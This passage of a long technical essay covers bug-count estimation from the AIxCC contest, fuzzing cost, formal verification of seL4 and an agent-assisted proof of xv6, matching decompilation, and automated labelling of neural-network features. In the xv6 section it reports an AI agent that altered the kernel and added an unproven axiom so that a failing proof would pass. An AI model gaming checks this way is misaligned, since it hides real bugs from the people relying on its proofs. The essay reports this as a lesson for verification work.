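The estimate is also too low when the searchers share a milder weakness. If each has a one in ten chance of finding each hard bug, the first will find about 45 bugs and the second about 35. They will have 24 or 25 in common, because they will rarely both find the same hard bug. The estimate rises to about 64, still far below 100.

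AIxCC provides a test of the formula because the number of planted bugs is known. The seven systems together can be treated as one searcher and Zhang and colleagues' plain fuzzer as the other. The systems found 54 bugs and the fuzzer found 34, with 32 in common. The formula therefore estimates a total of 54 × 34 / 32, or about 57. Together they had found 56, so an analyst who didn't know the true total would have concluded that one or two bugs remained, when there were actually seven.

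The plain fuzzer and the contest systems were not independent, since every system also contained fuzzers. The systems found 94% of the bugs the plain fuzzer had found, but only 76% of those it had missed. Bugs that were easy for one to find were usually easy for the other, so the overlap was large and the estimate of unfound bugs was too low.

The same method can give a rough estimate of how many natural bugs there were. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists six, four that other teams also found and two that no other team did. If all six are among the 25 that Zhang and colleagues count, the other six teams together found 23. The estimated total is then 6 × 23 / 4, or about 35, which would leave about ten unfound.

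That estimate is sensitive to small changes because the overlap is so small. If one of the four shared bugs had escaped the other teams, the estimate would have been 44. Using DARPA's first count of 18 gives an estimate of 24, fewer than the 25 bugs that reviewers eventually confirmed. All the teams searched through the same harnesses, so none of these estimates covers bugs in code that the harnesses don't reach.

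The estimate can also be too high. If one searcher is good at C and the other at Java, their lists will overlap very little even if together they have found almost everything. The estimate also rises when two reports of the same bug are not recognised as a match. In the example with 40 and 30 bugs, overlooking four of the 24 matches raises it from 50 to 60. The AIxCC teams often had difficulty matching reports, most clearly with the five nearly identical overflows in shadowsocks.

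### Why each new bug costs more

*Magma* (2020), a benchmark for fuzzers, cites Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk's 2020 paper *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*. A simple model shows how the work needed to find vulnerabilities can grow exponentially.

Suppose random inputs trigger one bug in a program once in a thousand tries, another once in ten thousand, a third once in a hundred thousand, and so on. A million inputs will probably reveal about four bugs. Finding a fifth takes about ten million inputs, and a sixth takes a hundred million. The computing required therefore grows exponentially with the number of bugs found, and finding k more in the same time takes 10ᵏ times as many machines.

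Finding the same bugs sooner takes much less extra computing power than finding new ones. Ten machines can find the first four bugs in about a tenth of the time one machine needs. Large-scale fuzzing is therefore well suited to catching easy mistakes soon after a programmer makes them, even if it makes slow progress on old code.

Under the model, a program can also have many bugs left when its residual risk is low. A thousand bugs that each have a one in a trillion chance of appearing add only one in a billion to the risk per input. An attacker needs only one of these bugs, but a fuzzer would almost never find them.

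Real programs won't follow this pattern exactly. The result depends on bugs being spread over a very wide range of difficulty, with no upper limit on how hard they can be to find.

### Whether reading the code changes the cost

A system that reads code doesn't have to find bugs in the order random inputs would reveal them. A constraint solver or an LLM can take a number such as 19,114,957 directly from the program. AIxCC systems found 22 planted bugs that plain fuzzing missed, without the computation that fuzzing would have needed to reach them. This is good evidence that the approach works on real software.

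The number of attempts an LLM needs to write a triggering input may also grow exponentially, in this case with the number of steps it has to get right. If it has an even chance of getting each of ten steps right and can only test the finished input, it will need about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. With 20 steps, it will need about a million. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two missed curl bugs to a similar build-up of errors.

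Checking each step separately greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. At two attempts per step on average, ten steps take about 20 attempts and 20 steps about 40. Giving LLMs tools to verify intermediate results, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, could therefore prevent exponential growth in the number of attempts for bugs of this kind. It wouldn't help with a bug that the LLM never raises as a possibility.

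The contest results don't show how the number of bugs found grows with spending. Atlantis spent $103,300 in total and proved 43 bugs, while BugBuster spent $39,800 and proved 41. FuzzingBrain spent more than twice as much as RoboDuck and proved six fewer. These figures can't be taken as evidence that each additional bug costs much more to find, because the systems differed in design and several broke down partway through.

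A proper test would run a single system on the same code with one, ten and a hundred times the budget. If each tenfold increase added about the same number of bugs, the cost would still grow exponentially with the number of bugs found, even if the system found many more than a fuzzer at the smallest budget. If each tenfold increase instead multiplied the number of bugs by nearly ten, the cost would be roughly proportional to the number found over that range.

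An LLM-based system may give different results each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues list this nondeterminism among the weaknesses of systems that rely on LLMs alone, but it makes estimation easier. Separate runs that share no notes are independent samples, so the Good-Turing method applies to them without adaptive bias. Suppose a team runs an LLM agent on a project 20 times, and eight of the bugs it finds each turn up in only one run. The team can expect about 8 / 20, or 0.4, new bugs from the next run. If every bug has turned up in several runs, more runs with the same setup are unlikely to find new ones. The estimate covers only bugs that this LLM can find with these instructions, because every run would miss the others.

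### Searches after the contest

Several finalists later searched other open-source projects. The open-source security foundation OpenSSF reports that 42-b3yond-6ug, the team behind BugBuster, found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components. The team found ten more in other software, including OpenLDAP, which organisations use to store user directories. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects with OSS-CRS, a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on open-source software. Developers had fixed nine of these and confirmed eight more.

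Team Atlanta's list includes PHP, a programming language from 1995, and memcached, a data store from 2003. After years of use, both evidently still had bugs that an automatic system could find, though some of these may be in recently added code.

These totals are good evidence that the systems work outside a contest, but they don't show how many vulnerabilities remain. An average of fewer than two found per project could mean that the projects had few vulnerabilities or that the search was shallow. To find out which, the team could fix what it found and search again, or run an unrelated system on the same versions and compare the findings. If the same system found little the second time, that would show only that it had nearly run out of bugs it could find.

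Stronger models may find bugs in programs where earlier models had stopped finding them. Zhang and colleagues write that LLMs improved notably at security work in early 2026, and single out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for its bug-finding results. In October 2025, curl's maintainer already suspected that many tools could find the bugs planted in curl, and mentioned products from Aisle and ZeroPath. An estimate made with one generation of tools can therefore become outdated even if the program does not change.

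More capable tools can also produce more reports than anyone has checked. curl's maintainer notes that some of these tools' reports are right and others wrong. Including unchecked reports would badly distort a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose two tools each report 600 issues. The first tool's list contains 40 real bugs and the second's contains 30, with 24 real bugs and no false alarms on both lists. Counting only the real bugs gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, but using the raw lists gives 600 × 600 / 24 = 15,000.

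None of these methods can show that a tool finds every bug in a project. A system that found all 63 planted bugs in AIxCC might have done so by chance while still missing up to about 5% of bugs like them, and it might miss far more of any other kind. If two searchers reported identical lists, the estimate of remaining bugs would be zero, however many both had missed. Showing that no bug of a given kind remains requires an argument that covers every input.

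## Complete accounts of programs and what they cost

For some programs, people have produced arguments that cover every input, such as the short argument that the repaired `greet` function never writes past its buffer. Rice's theorem states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

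People use "exhaustive" for three different achievements. A static analyser can show that no input causes a certain kind of error in a program. A proof of full functional correctness shows that a program meets its specification on every input. A full decompilation supplies source code for every byte of a binary.

### One kind of error on every input

A static analyser is sound if it never overlooks an error of the kind it checks for. Because of Rice's theorem, it can't also be right about every program, so a sound analyser sometimes warns about errors that can't happen. Here is a case where a simple one does so:

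```c
int table[10];
int i = x - x;    /* x is between 0 and 10 */
table[i] = 1;
```

The index `i` is always 0, so the last line is safe. But the analyser records only the lowest and highest value each variable could have. When it subtracts one number between 0 and 10 from another, it calculates that `i` lies between 0 − 10 = −10 and 10 − 0 = 10, so it warns that the program may write outside the table. The false alarm arises because the analyser has not recorded that both numbers are the same `x`. An analyser that tracks relations between variables would avoid it, but would need more computation.

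This imprecision lets the analyser avoid path explosion. The program that counts Bs among 100 characters has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but an analyser that tracks ranges needs only 100 steps. It finds that the count lies between 0 and 1 after the first character, between 0 and 2 after the second, and between 0 and 100 at the end. Since 25 is in that range, it treats the flawed `greet` function as reachable and warns about the overflow, but it doesn't produce an input that triggers it.

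The best-known success of this method is Astrée, developed at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. It aims to prove automatically that a C program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*). AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, reports that in 2003 Astrée proved this for the main flight-control software of an Airbus model. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports a 14-hour analysis of the Airbus A380's flight-control code with no false alarms.

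These results depended on the kind of program. Much of the code came from a generator that translated engineers' diagrams into C in a regular style. Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, a set of slides on the project, notes that critical software tends to follow restrictive rules and to contain very few bugs. Astrée's developers also designed it to handle digital filters and other calculations common in control software. A project summary in *INS*, from the French research funder ANR, says that an analyser can achieve zero false alarms if it specialises in one class of properties and programs. It describes programs whose parts run asynchronously as a much harder problem.

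Some human work remained even on suitable programs. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, reports that Astrée first produced a small number of false alarms, which the engineers then had to reduce to zero. Airbus couldn't ignore the alarms, because an unexplained warning might be a real error.

Astrée's result covers all inputs, but only for run-time errors and only under the user's assumptions about the program's environment. Feret (2013) lists the range of the inputs and the maximum running time among these assumptions, so the proof doesn't cover a sensor reading outside the declared range. The proof also doesn't show that the software flies the aircraft correctly. A program that moved the elevators in the wrong direction could pass without a warning. According to Mauborgne, Airbus had no formal specifications,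 and the project turned to implicit ones. An implicit specification, such as that a flight-control program shouldn't divide by zero, doesn't have to be written down.

### Everything a kernel does: seL4

Proving that a program is fully correct requires a specification of what it should do. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating-system core with unrestricted access to the hardware. In the paper *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification describes, whatever programs run on top of it. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that helps people write formal proofs and checks each step.

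They described the kernel in three layers:

- The abstract specification has 4,900 lines and describes what each system call does, but not how.
- The executable specification has 13,000 lines and adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code has 8,700 lines. The team wrote it by hand, for speed.

The proof shows that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that the lower layer never does anything the upper layer doesn't allow. For example, the upper layer might describe the threads waiting to run as a simple list, while the C code stores them as records with pointers to their neighbours. The proof then has to define when a set of linked records represents a given list, and show that whenever the C code adds a record, the result represents the same list with one more thread.

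That step works only if the pointers were in order beforehand, so the proof also needs an invariant, a condition that every operation in the kernel must preserve. An unrelated operation that damaged one pointer would invalidate the proof. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. The invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. (Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years, which includes design, documentation and programming.) The proof was 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years.

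Later changes could also take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to re-verify.

The proof rules out crashes, endless loops in system calls, and buffer overflows without a separate search for each. Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, though many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Ordinary use had left about 90% of the known defects in place, which is a useful check on the estimates in the previous section.

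The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly (instructions written by hand for the processor) and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later extended it with a proof that the binary correctly implements the C code. According to the seL4 project, an automatic tool checks the output of the compiler and linker, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, provided it uses only moderate optimisation. They still have to trust the assembly, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches, which people have reviewed but not proved correct.

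Extending the proof downwards doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the abstract specification is much shorter than the code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to find.

Such proofs remained rare because they were expensive. Trustworthy Systems gives an older figure of $200 to $400 per line for critical software with a formal proof. At that price, a program the size of Wireshark, the largest in the AIxCC final, would cost between one and two billion dollars.

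### Every byte of a binary: matching decompilation

Decompilation turns a binary back into source code. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes the purpose of decompilation as giving a human reverse engineer a readable interpretation of the binary. Ordinary decompilers produce readable code, but it may not compile or may behave slightly differently from the original.

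Matching decompilation sets a stricter test. Its practitioners look for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. Most of them are hobbyists who work on old console games such as Super Mario 64. They usually take one function at a time:

1. They identify the compiler and settings that the original developers used, since a different compiler would produce different instructions.
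2. They write C code that seems to do what the function's instructions do.
3. They compile it and compare the result with the original, instruction by instruction.
4. If the two differ, they adjust the code, for example by reordering variables or rewriting a loop, and try again.

Functions that nobody has matched yet stay as assembly, so the whole game can always be rebuilt and everyone can see how much is left.

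A full match accounts for every byte. It also guarantees the right behaviour on every input, in the sense that the rebuilt game does exactly what the original did, because it is the same file. But it doesn't establish any particular fact about that behaviour. Someone who decompiled the greeting program might write this:

```c
void func_1(char *a) {
    char b[16];
    strcpy(b, a);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", b);
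}
```

The names of local variables don't affect the instructions, so this code can match the original `greet` perfectly. A long input name still overflows the buffer. If the person decompiling `greet` noticed the bug and added a length check, the code would no longer match.

The purpose of the code is also missing. Suppose a function subtracts 5 from a number stored 12 bytes into a record. The C code matches whether its author calls that number `health`, `fuel` or `unknown_12`. To find the right name, somebody has to see where else the game uses the number, or play the game and watch what changes. The original developers' reasons for choosing 5 are not in the binary.

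LLMs can help recover lost names. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 system that used ChatGPT for this, and users considered 75% of its names good. A name that seems good may still be wrong, and comparing bytes would not reveal the error.

Comparing compiled bytes with the original gives an AI agent a precise way to check its own code. The survey describes a 2025 system that recompiles an LLM's output, runs it and returns any failures to the LLM for repair. An agent doing matching decompilation can use the same loop with the original bytes as the test. This test is much stronger than the ones AIxCC's patching agents had, because code that matches behaves like the original on every input, including untested ones. It is also harder to pass, because only some of the correct versions of a function compile to identical bytes. An agent's success at producing working code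 therefore doesn't show how often it could produce a match.

### Proofs written by agents

Proof assistants give agents a similarly strict test, because they accept a proof only if every step is valid. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed first. Until recently, LLMs couldn't write long enough proofs about real software.

Results on seL4 give some idea of the change. An earlier experiment with GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 theorems from the project. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a much smaller model that proved 52% of 660. The two sets of theorems differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows an seL4 theorem that LLMs still failed to prove after several rounds of error messages.

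In these experiments, people had already decided which theorems to prove and had supplied many of the supporting results. Choosing them was a large part of the original work. Proving half of a kernel's theorems doesn't make it half as likely to fail, since a single unproved theorem can leave a serious bug undetected.

In 2026, researchers began using general coding agents for software verification. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole theorems to Claude Code without adapting it to proofs. The most ambitious such result concerns a complete kernel.

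*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. xv6 was not designed to be verified. It runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system, both of which make proofs much harder. The table compares the project with the original seL4 proof.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
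|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2009 | 2026 |
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof is about | The C source code | The compiled binary |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort on the proof | About 20 person-years | 102 days, by two researchers with agents |

The proof starts from a published formal model of RISC-V, the processor design that xv6 runs on, and from the bytes of the compiled kernel. Its main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The proof also covers several other simple commands and files that survive a power cut.

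Nearly everything in the kernel has to work for this claim to be true. The kernel must load the right program, keep its memory separate from other programs', handle interruptions at any moment and recover the disk after a crash. If the user does something the theorem doesn't cover, such as overwriting the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer predicts the output, but it still guarantees that the kernel stays intact.

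The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a search program, as well as an error in the published processor model. A proof can catch bugs that a search can't, as one of the kernel bugs shows. Under the RISC-V standard, the processor starts up in a mode where the kernel must help keep track of which memory pages programs have used. xv6 neither did this nor switched the mode off. Its developers had tested it only on the emulator QEMU, which starts in the other mode by default, so a fuzzer could have run xv6 there indefinitely without triggering the bug.

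### How much help the agents needed

Two people working every day for 102 days amounts to 204 person-days, far below the six person-years that Klein and colleagues expected for a second kernel. The comparison is rough, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on a processor model and a logic for concurrent programs that others had developed since 2009. The two proofs also establish different things. seL4's proof shows that every system call finishes, whereas xv6's main theorem would hold even for a system that never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it does print. The theorem also doesn't show that one program can't learn another's secrets.

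The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting some cloud computers cost extra. The subscriptions were flat-rate, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing the agents used. It also leaves out the researchers' time, which was probably worth far more.

The researchers spent that time directing the agents. The surviving records contain 6,058 of their prompts, or about 59 a day, and roughly 9% of the sessions are missing. Most prompts were short, with a median of 13 words, and asked for something like a proof of a particular function. The longer ones dealt with design.

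Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing the concepts that make a large proof manageable. For the file system, they described every function by its effect on the raw contents of the disk, and the specifications became too long and fragile to finish. The agents completed the proofs after the researchers made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree as separate concepts. Agents also had trouble working out which part of the kernel controls which data when several cores run at once.

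On several large tasks, an agent spent days adding intermediate results without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would then discard the work and start again with more precise instructions. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. They attribute these failures to their own incomplete understanding of what they were asking for.

*Vero* gives a better idea of what agents can do without such guidance. For this test, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 software projects, each with several modules, into Lean, another proof assistant, and wrote or translated 2,705 specifications. In the main version, an agent has to write a project's code and prove that it meets every specification.

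The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 projects (63%). Ten went unsolved by any agent, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the hard projects needed a shared set of supporting results. Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw much the same weakness in xv6.

Agents are clearly better than people at keeping proofs up to date. The xv6 proof refers to the exact bytes of the kernel, so even a small edit to the source code breaks many parts of the proof, and few people would be willing to repair them by hand after every change. The researchers moved to a new version 26 times. Of the 25 updates they could time, the median took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the slowest took 12 hours.

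### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. Towards the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that the work was complete. It replied that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in the project's notes, in a long list of details that the researchers hadn't read in full.

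On another occasion, an agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function had a bug that the agent hadn't noticed. To get round this, it altered the kernel and added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. People can guard against this by having the assistant list every axiom that a theorem depends on, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did, but an unsuitable theorem is harder to detect.

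*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar errors in security software that agents wrote and proved correct in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. One data-encoding routine was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a routine for deriving cryptographic keys put parts of the result in the wrong order. Both passed every proof, and in one case "the proof was correct, but the relevant property had never been specified." Tests against known answers, trials with other software and human review of the specifications can catch such defects.

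Agents can find some bad specifications themselves. *Vero* lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, and such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method catches only specifications that contradict themselves or the supplied code, so it would miss a consistent specification of the wrong behaviour.

For xv6, the definitions behind the main theorem come to 4,627 lines, plus another 21,000 for the processor model. A determined reader could check the 4,627 lines in a few days. Nobody needs to read the other 1.6 million lines, and the researchers say they did not have to inspect the proofs. So the project produced a complete argument about a program, but not an explanation that anyone has read from beginning to end.

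### Whether the contests still set the limit

The xv6 result shows that automation can now do more than it did in the two contests, at least with two expert researchers directing it. It also weakens the argument that complete accounts are always too expensive to consider.

Size is still a serious obstacle. xv6 is less than half as long as libexif, the smallest project in the AIxCC final, yet the xv6 proof contains about 240 lines for every line of the kernel. At the same pace of 65 lines a day, a proof for Wireshark would take about 200 years. It could take less time, because much of the work on xv6 went into a reusable framework and more agents could work in parallel. But somebody would also have to specify how Wireshark should handle every network protocol it decodes.

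A proof that Wireshark never reads or writes outside its buffers would need a much shorter specification, because nobody would have to define correct output for each protocol. The proof would rule out many of the bugs that the contest systems looked for. It would still need invariants throughout the code, and the agents working on xv6 often needed people to find the right concepts for those.

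## Describing every component of a neural network automatically

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 showed that properties people had written down held for every input. Nobody has written a specification of what a language model should do, and its weights aren't divided into named functions. So researchers who want a complete account of a network have mostly tried to cover every component instead, by having one language model describe each part of another.

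### Labelling every neuron

Researchers at OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, treated each neuron separately:

1. They collected the passages of text that activated the neuron most strongly. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they used five passages of 64 tokens each.
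2. GPT-4 read the passages and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to, such as "years".
3. GPT-4 then saw only the description and some further text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
4. The researchers scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

The score is a Pearson correlation, which *NeuronScope* (2026) defines formally. If p is the predicted activation at a token, a the real one, and p̄ and ā their averages, then

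score = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here is a made-up example for a neuron with the label "years":

| | The | war | ended | in | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Real | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both rows average 2. The products of the differences from the average add up to 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 48 = 60. The squared differences add up to 80 for the predictions and 48 for the real values, so the score is 60 / √(80 × 48), or 0.97. If the neuron had responded at 8 to "war" and at 2 to "1945", the score would have been exactly 0. The score depends only on the pattern, so predicting 1 instead of 10 for "1945" would still have scored 0.97.

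OpenAI's summary of the work reports that more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Most of the neurons with good scores were "not very interesting". The "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

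### Testing the labels

A bad label can still get a high score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

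Huang and colleagues looked for such errors in 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 of these in the released data, while OpenAI reported "over 1,000".) For each of the 300, they had another language model list words and phrases that fitted the description, and put these into sentences. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it.

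On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday. Within this group, a higher original score didn't predict a better result.

OpenAI claimed only that the best descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues used a stricter test that counted any activation above zero, so some of the examples the descriptions missed may have been weak responses. That doesn't explain the failure on "Thursday", where the description predicted a response but the neuron didn't respond.

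Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way the labels suggested. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They swapped activations this way for neurons whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, times or places.

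On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words worked much better. So the network contained the information, but the labels were a poor guide to where it was. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, which suggests that single neurons are the wrong components to describe.

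### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. This is called superposition, and it would explain why one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a small additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the patterns.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the network's activations x into a much longer list of feature values f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

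f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ is a non-linear function that can set negative values to zero, and the matrices W and offsets b are learned in training. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could express the activity as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The penalty is lower for the third alone. If that pattern regularly appears when the text is about legal contracts, for example, the third feature is easier to label than either neuron.

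Autoencoders for modern language models commonly have between 100,000 and ten million features, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). People can't inspect that many, but an LLM can label them cheaply. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues showed an LLM 40 short passages for each feature and estimated the cost at $200 per million labels.

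They also changed the scoring. A typical feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of passages, so a good label has to distinguish the rare passages that activate it from the rest. In their "detection" test, an LLM receives the label and a mixture of passages and has to identify which ones activate the feature. This addresses part of Huang and colleagues' criticism, though a random mixture can still miss a rare exception.

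The labelling system couldn't describe some features because it had no examples of them activating. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, 15% didn't activate once in ten million tokens of text. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figure fell to 1%. Other features were hard to describe by their inputs. One made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple property of the preceding text predicted when it would activate. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues activated the feature artificially and had an LLM describe how the output changed.

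### What the autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder reconstructs activity only approximately, and the labels don't cover what it misses. Researchers usually report the share of the variation in activity that the reconstruction captures, called the variance explained, but this figure can be very misleading.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all the variance lies along one direction, which is easy to reconstruct. Only about 0.11% lies outside that direction, and the autoencoders leave 33% of that remainder unexplained. Across the models in the study, the standard autoencoders left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

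Another way to measure the loss is to replace the network's activity with the reconstruction and see how well the model still works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this kind on one layer of GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. With that layer's activity replaced, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

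A good reconstruction can also use the wrong features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the patterns. Another type found 99.9% of them. In a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features, so a researcher can't tell from the reconstruction alone whether an autoencoder has found them.

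Board games offer a partial check, because the researcher knows where the pieces are. In one experiment from the same survey, a network learned chess from written records of moves. Researchers reconstructed the board from the best autoencoder's features with a score of 0.85 out of 1. They scored 0.98 with probes, which are simple classifiers each trained to read one named property from the network's activity. The autoencoder's general list of features had therefore missed some of the network's information about the board, which probes for specific facts recovered.

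### From labels to an account

Even a complete and accurate list of labels would not show what the network computes, because that depends on how the components affect one another. For example, suppose two small networks rate film reviews, and each has one feature for the word "good" (G) and one for the word "not" (N), with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The first network's rating is G − N and the second's is G + N. The labels are identical, but the first network gives "not good" a rating of 0 and the second gives it 2.

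OpenAI acknowledges the same gap in its neuron descriptions. A neuron that activates on full stops might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "full stops" would fit both cases. A million features also form about 500 billion pairs that could interact.

The labels may not be specific enough. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* points out that one description can fit many features, so a correct description doesn't identify the feature it came from. *DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem called feature absorption, where a feature seems to follow a concept but a different feature activates instead in arbitrary cases. Scoring each feature separately doesn't reveal this, because each looks coherent by itself.

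Researchers have started to trace how features combine into circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. About 100 features accounted for most of the small model Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is"). But the survey notes that these circuits also include the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, which are unexplained. Removing some of those errors severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features depended on components that researchers could not interpret.

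### Proving a small model's accuracy

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to try to prove something with it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

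The researchers found that the models did this using attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a transformer's input influences its output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. If the input was 12, 60, 59 and 3, the 60 received about 77% of the attention, the 59 about 23%, and the others almost none. The model then copied the numbers in proportion to their attention, so 60 scored highest.

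There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With longer inputs this quickly becomes impossible. Gross and colleagues therefore used their explanation to find shorter proofs that the accuracy was at least a certain value:

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
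| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation throughout | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because of how these transformers combine their inputs. If a model is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third method replaces parts of the model with the simple behaviour that the explanation describes and assumes that everything left over does as much harm as it could.

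The third proof covers every input, but only for one property, accuracy, and the accuracy it guarantees is far below what the model achieves. The explanation it uses seems correct but incomplete, and the guarantee is weak because of small leftover effects that follow no known pattern. When the researchers simplified several parts separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible total error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They speculate that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers, so proofs about other networks may have the same problem.

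*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. This test is much harder than predicting activations. It also requires a precisely stated task, such as finding the largest of four numbers, so it can't be applied to a task as vague as "answer the user's question well".

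### Models with few connections

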